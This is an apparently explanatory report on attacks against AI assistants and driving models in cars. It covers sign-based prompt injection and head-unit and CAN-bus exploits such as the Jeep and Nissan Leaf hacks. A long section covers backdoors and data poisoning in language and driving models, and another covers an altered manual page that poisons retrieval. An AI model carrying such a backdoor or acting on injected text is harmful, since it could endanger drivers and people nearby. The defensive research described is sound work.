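Some evidence suggests that related models are entering real driving systems. Rivian trains its Large Driving Model in a similar way to a language model. Wang and Liu mention Lingo-1, a prototype from the British company Wayve that explains driving decisions in ordinary language. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the sign study, expects vision-language models to "play a major role" in future robots and vehicles. Carmakers also have a practical reason to use such models, because driverless cars have struggled to understand people directing traffic.

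None of this shows that a sign could take control of a car on sale today. A model trained with language-model methods may not follow written instructions, and a model that explains a decision may not be the one that made it. The risk depends largely on whether the model's output can reach the steering and brakes without passing a check that is independent of the model.

### Checks between sensors

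An independent check can be fairly simple. If radar detects an object ahead, ordinary software can block acceleration towards it, whatever is written on a sign. This would probably have stopped the robot car in the sign experiment, where the model's answer was the driving command. The check has to run outside the model, because RoboDriveVLM's results show that giving the same model more sensors is not enough.

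Wang and Liu suggest similar checks on the model's inputs. For example, if a message gives the speed of the car ahead as 33 metres per second but radar measures 30, the software can reject the message. Small values are harder to check because a 10% change in a slow sideways movement could be smaller than the sensor's normal error. An attacker who can spoof the radar may defeat the comparison altogether.

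*Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a car's other sensors can help detect malicious voice commands. A cabin camera could also show whether the driver's lips moved, but this check would miss a hidden command played while the driver is speaking.

Collision checks are also much better at preventing dangerous acceleration than unnecessary braking. If a false sign makes the car stop on a motorway when the road ahead is clear, the front radar detects no obstacle, but the car behind may not stop in time. The software could slow the car gently until a map or another sensor confirms the instruction, and brake hard only for obstacles that the sensors detect. This would make false signs less dangerous, but the car would also respond more slowly to genuine signs it could not confirm.

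## Wireless links and the networks inside the car

An attacker who takes over the head unit can record the cabin and send requests towards the control units, just as the assistant's software can, without having to mislead a model. Researchers have broken into head units over mobile data and Bluetooth, and in at least two cases they then operated parts of a real car.

### From the radio to the control units

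Mobile data works at any distance and usually arrives at the telematics unit, which passes it to the head unit. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth usually connect directly to the head unit, but their range is short, so an attacker has to be fairly close.

The software at the end of each link must process some data before it can authenticate the sender. If it copies too much data into a fixed-size space in memory, the excess can overwrite neighbouring data and make the device run the attacker's code. This error is called a buffer overflow.

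Securelist's *God Mode On* describes a buffer overflow that the security company Kaspersky found in the modem of a Chinese car's head unit. The attack works early in a 3G connection, before the network's protections start, and would presumably require a fake base station. The modem shared a chip with the processor that ran Android. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT (2025), the researchers used a hardware weakness to get from the modem to that processor and gained full control of Android. They ran the video game Doom on the screen but did not report controlling a car.

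An attacker with full control of Android may still be unable to reach the brakes. In many head units, a second, smaller chip handles all messages to and from the car's internal networks. A gateway then filters traffic between those networks, and infotainment is typically on a different network from body functions, driver assistance and the chassis.

### Why the CAN bus accepts forged messages

Most of these internal networks use the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), which Bosch introduced in 1986. A traditional CAN message consists mainly of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier shows what the message is about, such as wheel speed, and how urgent it is, but not which device sent it. Every control unit on the same wires receives the message and acts on it if its software uses that identifier.

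The checksum detects electrical interference but not forgery, because any sender can calculate a correct one. This design was reasonable when an attacker had to be inside the car with access to its wiring.

The security company Fortify Labs showed the effect on its own BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup truck, for an Australian television documentary. The researchers connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to a CAN line to imitate a compromised control unit. The Raspberry Pi switched off the headlights and started the wipers, according to Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026).

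Forging a message is not always enough, because the real control unit keeps sending its own. An attacker can instead send diagnostic commands, which workshops use to make a control unit do something once, such as sound the horn. These commands usually have no competing messages.

### The Jeep Cherokee

In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They entered the head unit through a service that was open to the mobile network. They were then able to replace the software on the chip between the head unit and the CAN bus because the chip did not check for a valid signature. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

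### The Nissan Leaf

Ten years later, researchers at the security company PCAutomotive presented a similar attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf at the Black Hat Asia conference. They developed it on a test bench built from parts bought on eBay and at a Budapest junkyard, then demonstrated it on a car. Evdokimov and Motspan (2025), in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, describe five stages:

1. **Entry:** The head unit's Bluetooth software had buffer overflows in the code for hands-free calls, and it ran with full administrator rights. The car accepted a new phone only while the pairing menu was open, but then required no confirmation. The researchers suggested jamming the radio signal to get the driver to open the menu.
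2. **Persistence:** A flaw in the main chip's start-up checks, publicly known since 2017, allowed the attackers' changes to survive a restart.
3. **Remote control:** The firewall restricted outgoing connections but did not filter the lookups that turn internet names into addresses. The researchers hid their traffic in those lookups and no longer had to be near the car.
4. **The second chip:** This chip sent only messages with approved identifiers and verified signatures on new software, so it was better protected than the Jeep's. But it also had a buffer overflow, which let the researchers send any CAN message.
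5. **The gateway:** It let a block of 256 identifiers through from the infotainment network to four of the five other networks. The block included diagnostic commands for the doors and the steering.

SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reported that researchers who hacked a Nissan Leaf could track the car, record conversations, and operate the doors, windows, mirrors, lights, wipers and horn. They could also turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. They did not control the accelerator or brakes, according to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025).

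Evdokimov and Motspan list ten flaws, eight of them with CVE numbers. CyberInsider reports eleven, apparently because it counts the 2017 flaw twice.

TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* describes the attack as relatively minor because it affects one model year and the attacker cannot see the road. But Evdokimov and Motspan note that other devices may use the same Bluetooth software, and an attacker who wants to cause a crash does not need to see the road.

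PCAutomotive reported the flaws to Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. Bosch, which supplied the head unit, said in September 2024 that Nissan had given it no information about them. Nissan declined to tell SecurityWeek what it had done to fix them, so outsiders cannot easily judge which cars are still vulnerable.

### Pwn2Own and the Bluetooth alarms

Pwn2Own Automotive is a competition that pays researchers for breaking into car-related products. In January 2026, it awarded $1,047,000 for 76 previously unknown flaws (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). Most of the targets were electric-car chargers and aftermarket head units, which owners buy separately. In the daily results, 14 entries broke into the same Alpine head unit, though several reused a flaw another team had already shown.

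Two results are closer to carmakers' own systems. Childs reported that the French company Synacktiv combined two flaws to break into Tesla's infotainment system through USB. Another researcher used three flaws against Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for head units, for a prize that Childs put at $40,000. The competition is good evidence that skilled teams can break into head units, but these results do not show that anyone got past a gateway.

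Some aftermarket devices bypass the gateway because installers splice them directly into a car's wiring, including the door locks, ignition and CAN bus. In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six alarm and remote-control systems that use Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) and found critical flaws in three.

The most common vulnerable system, KARR, used the same secret key in every device. An attacker within about five yards could unlock the doors or stop a parked car from starting. According to the University of California San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026), the university's team first identified 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles and later raised the estimate to at least 2.2 million.

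Dealers often installed KARR before selling the car, and it stayed active even if the buyer declined to pay for it. The manufacturer released a fix on 20 July 2026, 18 months after the researchers reported the flaw. Owners have to install the fix through an app, but many do not know they have the device.

### What a hijacked head unit adds when there is an assistant

None of the attacks above involved a language model, but the BYD test included a voice assistant. Fortify Labs needed physical access to install its software on the head unit, but the software then worked over the internet with only low privileges.

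According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Took Control Of A BYD For TV*, the researcher Dan Hreszczuk used the car's microphones to record a journalist saying "Hey Siri". Hreszczuk then played the recording, followed by new commands, through the car's speakers, and the journalist's iPhone revealed personal details and phone numbers from its contacts. Subtracting the car's own audio from its microphone signal does not protect a separate phone from this attack.

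BYD responded that software can use the microphone and location only after the driver accepts an on-screen prompt, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). The prompt is an obstacle to a remote attacker, but probably less of one to a valet or an abusive partner, who could accept it while installing the software. BYD is preparing an update to close the route that Fortify Labs used.

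An attacker who fully controls a head unit running a language-model assistant could probably do more. The possibilities below are inferences from how such systems work, not published results from a car.

An attacker who has compromised the head unit could record from the microphone at any time, without waiting for the wake phrase. They could also read any conversation history stored there, and perhaps use the owner's signed-in session to download more from the cloud. Stolen access tokens could give them the same cloud access. Secure hardware can stop an attacker from copying a key, but malicious software may still be able to use the key while running on the head unit.

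The attacker could also imitate the assistant's tool calls. If software on the head unit turns "open the glove box" into a network message, the attacker can produce the same message without involving the model. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not prevent this, and the attacker could switch off an enforcement layer running on the same computer. They could also change what the driver hears, so that the assistant says a door is locked when it is open.

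### What an attacker cannot do with words alone

A prompt injection gives an attacker much less power than control of the head unit.

| | Controls only the assistant's words | Fully controls the head unit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle functions | Those with a tool | Any that the second chip, gateway and control units allow |
| Microphone | Speech that reaches the model during a session | Any sound, at any time |
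| Access tokens | Can cause a tool to use them | Can use them directly and perhaps copy them |
| Enforcement layer on the head unit | Still applies | Can be bypassed |
| After a restart | Gone, unless stored in memory | May remain |

In a properly built system, the attacker in the middle column cannot send arbitrary CAN messages, install software or change the gateway's rules, because no tool does these things.

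The Android Open Source Project's *Vehicle system isolation* describes several checks that would still apply in Android Automotive. The system checks an app's permissions, accepts only defined kinds of data, and checks at a lower layer which messages are allowed. The project's *9.14. Automotive Vehicle System Isolation*, which dates back to at least Android 8.1, also requires carmakers to prevent apps from flooding the vehicle network.

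A carmaker can undo this protection with a badly designed tool, such as one called "run diagnostic command" that accepts any text. That tool would give the model, and anyone who misleads it, nearly the access that the Leaf researchers worked hard to get. A buffer overflow in the software that reads tool calls could also let an attacker who misleads the model take control of the head unit.

### Network defences

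#### Separate domains

A carmaker can run the assistant, the instrument display and the cameras in separate compartments of the head unit. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, enforces the boundaries. Fortify Labs credited the Shark 6's hypervisor and Android's access rules with keeping the lab's software from reaching the cameras. The researchers did not try to gain higher privileges, so the test does not show how well the separation would withstand a stronger attack.

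#### Gateway allow-lists

The gateway should block every message from the head unit except those on a short list. For the assistant, the list might contain climate and seat settings but no steering commands. The Leaf's list was too broad. The gateway could accept diagnostic commands only from the physical workshop connector, and only while the car is parked.

An allow-list cannot distinguish a genuine command from a forged one if both are permitted. If the head unit is allowed to open the front trunk, an attacker who controls the head unit can open it too. The gateway can still apply conditions that do not depend on the head unit, such as blocking the trunk command above walking speed.

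#### Message authentication

Control units can share a secret key and use it to add a short code, or tag, to each message. The sender calculates

tag = MAC(*K*, identifier, data, counter)

where MAC is a cryptographic function and *K* is the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The counter prevents an attacker from recording a valid message and replaying it later.

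Traditional CAN has little room for this. One common format from AUTOSAR, an industry group that sets standards for car software, uses a 24-bit tag and 8 bits of the counter. Together these take up four of a message's eight data bytes. A random guess at the tag has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of succeeding. At 1,000 guesses per second, an attacker would need nearly five hours on average, so the receiver should also respond to repeated failures. A newer version, CAN FD, carries up to 64 data bytes per message, which leaves room for longer tags.

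Message authentication does not help if the attacker controls a unit that holds the right key, so the head unit should have keys only for the functions it needs. A weak scheme also provides little protection. The Leaf's head unit checks that it is in the right car by sending a challenge to another unit, but the researchers worked out a table with the correct answer to every challenge.

#### Mutual authentication with the cloud

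The car and the carmaker's server should verify each other's identity before they exchange commands. This stops someone on a fake mobile network from posing as the carmaker. One of the Leaf flaws let an attacker intercept the head unit's update traffic, which proper authentication should prevent.

This defence does not stop attacks on the modem before the secure connection begins. It also fails if an attacker takes over the telematics unit, because the server will then receive valid credentials, as it did in the Mercedes-Benz case. The server's operator still has to limit what each car may request and check for the backend flaws described earlier.

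#### Intrusion detection

Software can watch for unusual traffic, such as a CAN message that arrives twice as often as normal or a head unit that makes thousands of internet name lookups. The Leaf's head unit had no intrusion detection. *Threat Analysis and Detection in In-Vehicle Infotainment System* (Kang and Kim, 2025) examined 11 attack scenarios on Automotive Grade Linux and proposed a way to detect four of them with Suricata, an existing network monitor.

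A single diagnostic command that unlocks a door may not look unusual, and the door will already be open when an alarm reaches the carmaker. Detection is more useful for finding an attacker who keeps access to a car for weeks, or an attack repeated across a fleet.

Carmakers can also check a car for known weaknesses before selling it. *Bluetooth Security Testing with BlueToolkit* describes a tool that tests for 44 Bluetooth attacks over the air, without details of the car's hardware or software. The tool might not find new flaws like those in the Leaf.

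### Older cars

Some of these defences are hard to add after a car leaves the factory. A carmaker may be able to tighten the gateway's list with a software update, but message authentication requires every affected control unit to store keys securely and check tags quickly enough. Older units may lack the hardware, and their messages may already use all eight bytes, leaving no room for a tag. Replacing one unit is not enough, because the units it communicates with must support the same scheme.

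An assistant is much easier to add to an existing car, as GM has done with Gemini, but installing it does not by itself change the networks behind the head unit. For an older car with weak internal protection, the safest choice may be to give the assistant fewer tools than it has in a new model. That limits what a prompt injection can do, but it does not protect the car against someone who takes over the head unit, including through the malware described in Kaspersky (2026), which the next sections cover.

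## Tampering with training data and reference documents

An attacker can also influence a model before it reaches the car, by changing the data developers train it on or the documents it searches before answering. Security researchers call both attacks "poisoning". The published experiments on driving use research models, simulators and recorded scenes, not cars on the road.

### Where the data comes from

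A carmaker usually starts with a supplier's base model, trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as spoken requests paired with the right tool calls. Once the cars are on the road, they can send back recordings and drivers' corrections for the next round of training.

An assistant may also use a retrieval store, which holds documents such as owner's manuals and service bulletins. Software searches the store for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context.

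Carmakers publish little about who controls this data, so the table is based on how such systems generally work.

| Data | Who can add to it or change it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's training text | The supplier, and indirectly anyone who publishes on the web | The supplier. The carmaker usually receives only the finished model |
| Fine-tuning examples | The carmaker's staff, labelling contractors and dataset providers | The carmaker |
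| Recordings and corrections from the fleet | Drivers, passengers, people near the car, and anyone who has taken over its computers | The carmaker's filters, and staff who review a sample |
| Manuals and service documents | Technical writers, translators, parts suppliers, and anyone with a stolen staff account | The documentation team, if somebody reviews each change |

Outsiders can reach the fleet data most easily. Rivian's cars, for example, pick out interesting events for training, so an attacker who stages a strange scene may improve its chances of selection. A poisoned example also needs a wrong answer, however. Staff who label the scene will probably label it correctly, but if the model learns by imitating drivers, an attacker driving their own car can supply both the scene and the wrong reaction. Corrections to an assistant have the same weakness, since the driver provides both the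 request and the supposedly right response.

### What a backdoor does

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary testing will probably detect that. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger might be a word, an object by the road or a style of writing.

Let *f* be the clean model and *f\** the model with the backdoor. Two conditions then hold:

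*f\**(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) for an ordinary input *x*

*f\**(*x* + *t*) = *y* for an input that contains the trigger *t*

where *y* is the output the attacker wants.

An accuracy test averages over many inputs. If a share *p* of them contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower the measured accuracy by at most *p*. Suppose a red balloon appears in one of 10,000 test images and always makes the model fail. Accuracy then falls by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. If the test images contain no balloons, accuracy doesn't fall.

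In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On average, the models' accuracy on four general benchmarks was within about 2.5% of that of comparable clean models.

### How few documents are enough

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. To test this assumption, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

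Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document had an ordinary opening, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

Attacks using 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

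Poisoning the fine-tuning data gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The figure of 250 is not a threshold for a car's assistant, because producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, writing a particular tool call in a particular situation. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor in a base model survives the later training that turns it into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Still, a carmaker shouldn't count on a large dataset to dilute a small amount of poisoned data.

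### Backdoors in driving models

Two studies from 2024 showed that language models that make driving decisions can have backdoors. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of attacks called BALD. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 to choose manoeuvres from written descriptions of traffic. The backdoors made the models change lanes wrongly in a motorway simulator, or accelerate towards an obstacle in scenes from a driving dataset.

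| Trigger | Success in the motorway simulator | Success on the driving dataset |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual word in the model's prompt | 100% | 100% |
| A particular scene, such as a grey bin ahead | 74–100% | 36–86% |
| An unusual word in a retrieved document | 95–100% | 35.5% |

To use the word trigger, an attacker must be able to change the model's input while the car is driving, and someone who can do that may have easier ways to cause harm. The scene trigger is more practical, because anyone can put a bin by the road, but it was less precise. In the simulator, PaLM 2 misbehaved in 42% of scenes that merely resembled the trigger, which a carmaker might notice in testing.

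The other early attack, BadVLMDriver, used everyday objects as triggers. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used image-editing software to add objects such as footballs and traffic cones to 3,000 road photographs. They then trained two general-purpose models to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when the object appeared. The attack succeeded on 57% to 90% of edited photographs, depending on the object, the action and the model. In a test on 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, one model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of them. The training barely changed that model's scores on two general benchmarks.

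In both studies, the attacker trains the model and then offers it to developers, so the results apply most directly to a carmaker that uses a model from an untrustworthy source. All the models in these studies are also now old.

Newer attacks use subtler triggers and cause other kinds of harm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to slow models down. They added faint reflections to 10% of the training images and put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answers. When a reflection appeared later, the models produced the passage 0% to 46% of the time, depending on the reflected object and the wording. In one test, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. Longer answers delay the car's response only if it waits for the whole answer before acting.

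Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, triggered a backdoor by combining graffiti on a building with a question in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on two small research models, and with 10% it always succeeded. On the larger model, a translated question alone succeeded 95% of the time on average, compared with 12% for graffiti alone. Apart from the averages, every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the researchers tested few triggered examples. The tampered models also scored better than the clean ones on most measures of ordinary performance, so a developer choosing a model by benchmark scores might prefer them.

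*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a model that predicts the next few frames of a driving video. A separate program uses the predicted frames to plan the car's path. The attack adds an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the first four frames of some training clips but not to the next four, so the model learns to predict that such riders disappear.

With 5% of the clips poisoned, the model erased the rider and the planner kept going in 86.2% of triggered tests, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. A rider in blue caused the same failure 24.6% of the time. The attack did not alter the planner's training examples, so checking them would have found nothing wrong. The model was a video model rather than a language model, and the planned paths did not control a car.

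Attackers may also need less poisoned training data than before. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that, in tests on robot-control models, produced the attacker's chosen result 78.2% of the time with 1% of the training demonstrations poisoned. The strongest earlier method succeeded 15.5% of the time.

Most of these attacks require access to the training files. Planting the *BadDreamer* backdoor, for example, requires footage in which a rider vanishes between two frames, which nobody could produce by riding past a fleet car. A dishonest labelling contractor or a compromised dataset is therefore a more realistic source for this kind of backdoor than a stranger on the road.

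### One altered manual page

An attacker can poison a retrieval store without any model training. For example, they could use a stolen staff account to edit the online copy of an owner's manual.

1. A red light in the shape of an oil can comes on, and the driver asks the assistant what it means.
2. Software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the manual passages with the most similar numbers. The page on the oil pressure light comes first, as it should.
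3. The original page told drivers to stop as soon as it was safe and switch off the engine, because low oil pressure can ruin an engine within minutes. The altered page tells them that the light often comes on in cold weather and can wait until the next service.
4. The model reads the page and passes on the advice, perhaps with the correct page number.

Every part of the assistant has worked as its developers intended. As with the fake doctor's appointment, the text contains no instruction for a classifier to detect.

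The model might still ignore the false advice about the oil light, because its training data probably repeats many times that drivers should stop for one. Models sometimes ignored false advice in the plug-in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. If the attacker instead changes the tyre pressure for one version of one car, the model has much less training text to compare the false figure with.

BALD provides limited evidence on this kind of attack. Jiao and colleagues planted documents that were factually correct but contained a trigger word, and the attack worked only because the model already had a backdoor. The software also had to retrieve the planted document. When the document described a very specific scene, a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, the attack nearly always succeeded. When the scene was more general, the software retrieved the document only about a third of the time.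 An attacker who edits an existing manual page avoids this problem, because the page is already the best match for the question.

The altered page differs from a training-time backdoor mainly in how long it lasts and how hard it is to remove.

| | Altered manual page | Backdoor from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts until someone restores the page and every stored copy | Can carry over into later models built on the same one, though clean training may weaken it |
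| Reach | Questions that retrieve the page, in every car that uses the store | Any input with the trigger, in every product that uses the model |
| Detection | A person can read the page and compare it with the original | The change is spread across the model's parameters |
| Repair | Restore the page and rebuild the search index | Retrain or replace the model, test it again and update the cars |

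A poisoned shared manual reaches many more people than poisoned assistant memory, which usually affects one account or one car. If the cars keep offline copies of the manual, fixing it takes longer because each car has to download the corrected page.

### Personal data that a model memorises

A model can also leak its training data. Training makes a model more likely to output the text it was trained on, and sometimes the model memorises a passage and can reproduce it word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early language model, by generating large amounts of text and searching it for memorised passages.

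Recordings from a car's assistant could contain home addresses, contacts' names and conversations between passengers. If a carmaker fine-tunes a model on them, the model might repeat part of one person's request when a stranger asks it a question. Text that appears many times in the training data is the most likely to leak, and a driver who asks for the same address every evening produces many copies of it.

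Research on backdoors gives some indirect evidence that fine-tuned models reproduce their training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) used a published scanner to extract text from models with and without backdoors. Of the 284 different strings extracted, 35 were training text or parts of a template. The strings were not drivers' conversations, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a car's assistant.

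Data that a model has memorised is hard to control. If a driver asks the carmaker to delete their recordings, deleting the files does not change a model already trained on them. The carmaker also cannot set permissions on a single memorised fact. Personal facts are safer in a database, where ordinary software can check who is requesting them and delete an entry completely.

### Defences

#### Records of origin

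A carmaker can record where each dataset, model and document came from, who changed it and which model versions used it. If a labelling contractor turns out to be dishonest, the carmaker can use this record to find the contractor's examples and the models trained on them, although the record alone does not reveal poisoned data. Without the record, the only safe response may be to retrain every model.

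The record will not cover the base model's training data if the supplier does not disclose it. The carmaker can at least ask what checks the supplier made and confirm that the model file it received is the one the supplier released.

#### Signed datasets and documents

Digital signatures would prevent the attack on the manual if the retrieval software rejected every page without a valid signature. The signing key has to be inaccessible to ordinary staff accounts, and a second person should approve each change. Otherwise the attacker could get the altered page signed.

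Cars could also sign their recordings before uploading them. This would expose later edits like those in *BadDreamer*, but not a staged scene or a false correction, because those recordings are genuine. This is an inference from how signatures work, as the driving studies above did not measure how much signing would help.

#### Filtering fleet data

A filter can be useful even if it misses many poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. A filter that removed 60% of them would have reduced 250 to 100, so the attacker would have needed 625 to get 250 through. The numbers for driving data may be quite different, but the same reasoning applies.

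A carmaker can also limit how many training examples it takes from one car, account or location. With a limit of five per car, an attacker would need 50 cars to contribute 250 examples. The limit gives little protection against an attacker who has broken into the server that receives all the recordings.

Filters that look for suspicious content have a more basic weakness, because a model can learn an attacker's response to a prompt even when neither appears in the training data. Souly and colleagues cite research in which this happened.

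#### Searching for triggers

Testers can try many possible triggers and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This overstates what a real tester could achieve, because they would not know to include the trigger in the list. Longer triggers are also much harder to search for, since 24,000 tokens can form nearly 14 trillion sequences of three. Methods that used the model's internal calculations to build a trigger never found the real one, but they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

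Another approach looks for poisoned training examples that a model has memorised. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract these examples and looks for strings that recur in them. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

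Other scanners have similar limits. The scanner tested in *Localize-and-Detect* flagged none of 18 models in which a type of task, rather than a particular string, set off the bad behaviour. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to a trigger based on the word "deployment". None of them set off the backdoor, though such phrases can still help a tester decide where to look.

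These text searches would not find a visual trigger such as a red balloon. For a driving model, testers could edit common objects into road scenes, as the attackers did, and check whether the planned path changes for no good reason. They can't try every object, but they can cover the ones likely to appear on the road.

Software can also remove suspicious words from the input while the model is in use. Jiao and colleagues found that removing the ten most unusual words cut the success rate of their word trigger from 100% to 24%, but their scene trigger still worked 76% of the time. Accuracy on normal inputs also fell from 74% to 64%, and each decision took almost eight times as long.

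#### Comparing with a clean model

A carmaker that has a clean version of the same model can compare the two to look for a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10% in some models with backdoors, even though average accuracy hardly changed. Whether scores rose or fell depended on the backdoor, so an unexpected improvement can also be a warning sign.

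A carmaker that buys a finished model often has no clean version to compare it with. It can still check its own fine-tuning by training the same base model with and without a new batch of fleet data. This takes two training runs instead of one, and both versions will share any backdoor already in the base model.

An attacker can also try to hide a backdoor by training the tampered model to match a clean one on ordinary inputs. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, backdoors that made a model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training had ruined. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time.

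#### Retraining on clean data

Further training can weaken a backdoor even if nobody has found the trigger. Ni and colleagues retrained a model whose backdoor was triggered by footballs on up to 3,000 clean images, and the attack's success rate fell to as low as zero. They considered this impractical for companies that rely on outside models, because it takes about as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model. A carmaker with its own fleet recordings could probably do this retraining.

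*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes from earlier research that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but that training designed to remove them can reduce the risk. The carmaker has to test the model in the form that runs in the car, because some backdoors appear only after compression, which the next section covers.

#### Collecting less data

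A model cannot memorise a recording that the carmaker never collected. The car can remove names, phone numbers and exact addresses before it uploads a request, or send only the corrected tool call. A model does not need the rest of the conversation to learn that "warm my seat" should not open a window. Removing duplicate requests also makes memorisation less likely.

Automatic removal will miss some personal details, especially in speech, so developers should also test the finished model. They can add invented phone numbers to the training data and then try to make the model reproduce them. If it does, it has probably memorised real numbers too.

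Collecting less data can make poisoning harder to investigate, because investigators may need the original recording to tell whether an example was poisoned. A carmaker could keep the originals for a short, fixed period in a separate store that the training software cannot read.

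## Running, storing and updating the model

The model running in a car may differ from the one the carmaker tested. Engineers usually compress a model before it runs on a head unit, which can change its behaviour, and a later update can replace it. Where the model runs affects who can access it and how quickly the carmaker can fix it.

### Cloud, car or both

The table compares the possible arrangements based on how such systems work, because nobody appears to have measured the differences in cars. Weights are a model's parameters.

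| | Cloud | Car | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can reach | Servers that handle many drivers' requests. Owners never hold the weights | The weights and the software that runs them, on hardware anyone can buy | Both, though the model in the car is usually smaller and less valuable |
| When the connection drops | The assistant stops. Buttons and any offline voice commands still work | The assistant continues without live information such as traffic | The small model takes over and can do less |
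| How fast the carmaker can fix a flaw | Often within hours, once a fix exists | Days to months, because every car has to install the update | Hours for the cloud part, days to months for the rest |

Rivian's assistant is a split system that combines cloud and in-car models. An attacker can jam the mobile signal to force such a system to use the smaller in-car model, which may be easier to mislead. The carmaker can allow for this by giving the in-car model fewer tools, for example access to the climate controls but not the front trunk.

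### Model servers open to the internet

A carmaker that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has to secure the server as well as the model, which many people who run such servers don't do.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used a search engine for internet-connected systems to look for 15 programs that people use to run language models or build on them. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 publicly reachable services. Nearly half ran Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The commonest problems were:

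- **No encryption.** 129,811 services, just over 40%, accepted plain HTTP.
- **Meaningless certificates.** More than 210,000 had a certificate with a missing or generic name, so a visitor could not verify who ran the server.
- **No login.** Of 384 Ollama services in a sample, 309 responded to requests without credentials. Strangers could list the installed models on 75% of the sample and use the text generator on 57%.

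The total overstates the number of exposed models, because it includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, a general programming tool. Software for larger deployments was also much less likely to respond without a login. Of 362 sampled services running vLLM, which companies use to serve many users at once, only 10 did. The study did not look at carmakers separately.

A stranger who reaches a carmaker's model server can run up costs but can't necessarily operate a car, because the server sends the model's tool calls back to the stranger. If the server also lets the stranger replace the model, every car that uses the server gets the replacement. On two thirds of the sampled Ollama services, the function for downloading a new model responded, though that doesn't prove the download would have worked. Carmakers should keep the server on a private network and accept requests only from their own software.

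### What a shared cache reveals

A model must process a whole prompt before it starts to reply. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a developer's standing instructions, so servers store the intermediate results in a cache and reuse them to reply sooner when another prompt starts the same way. If several customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt and time how long the reply takes to begin. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text.

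In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers and found that seven, including OpenAI, shared prompt caches among all customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. Large providers now generally keep a separate cache for each account or organisation.

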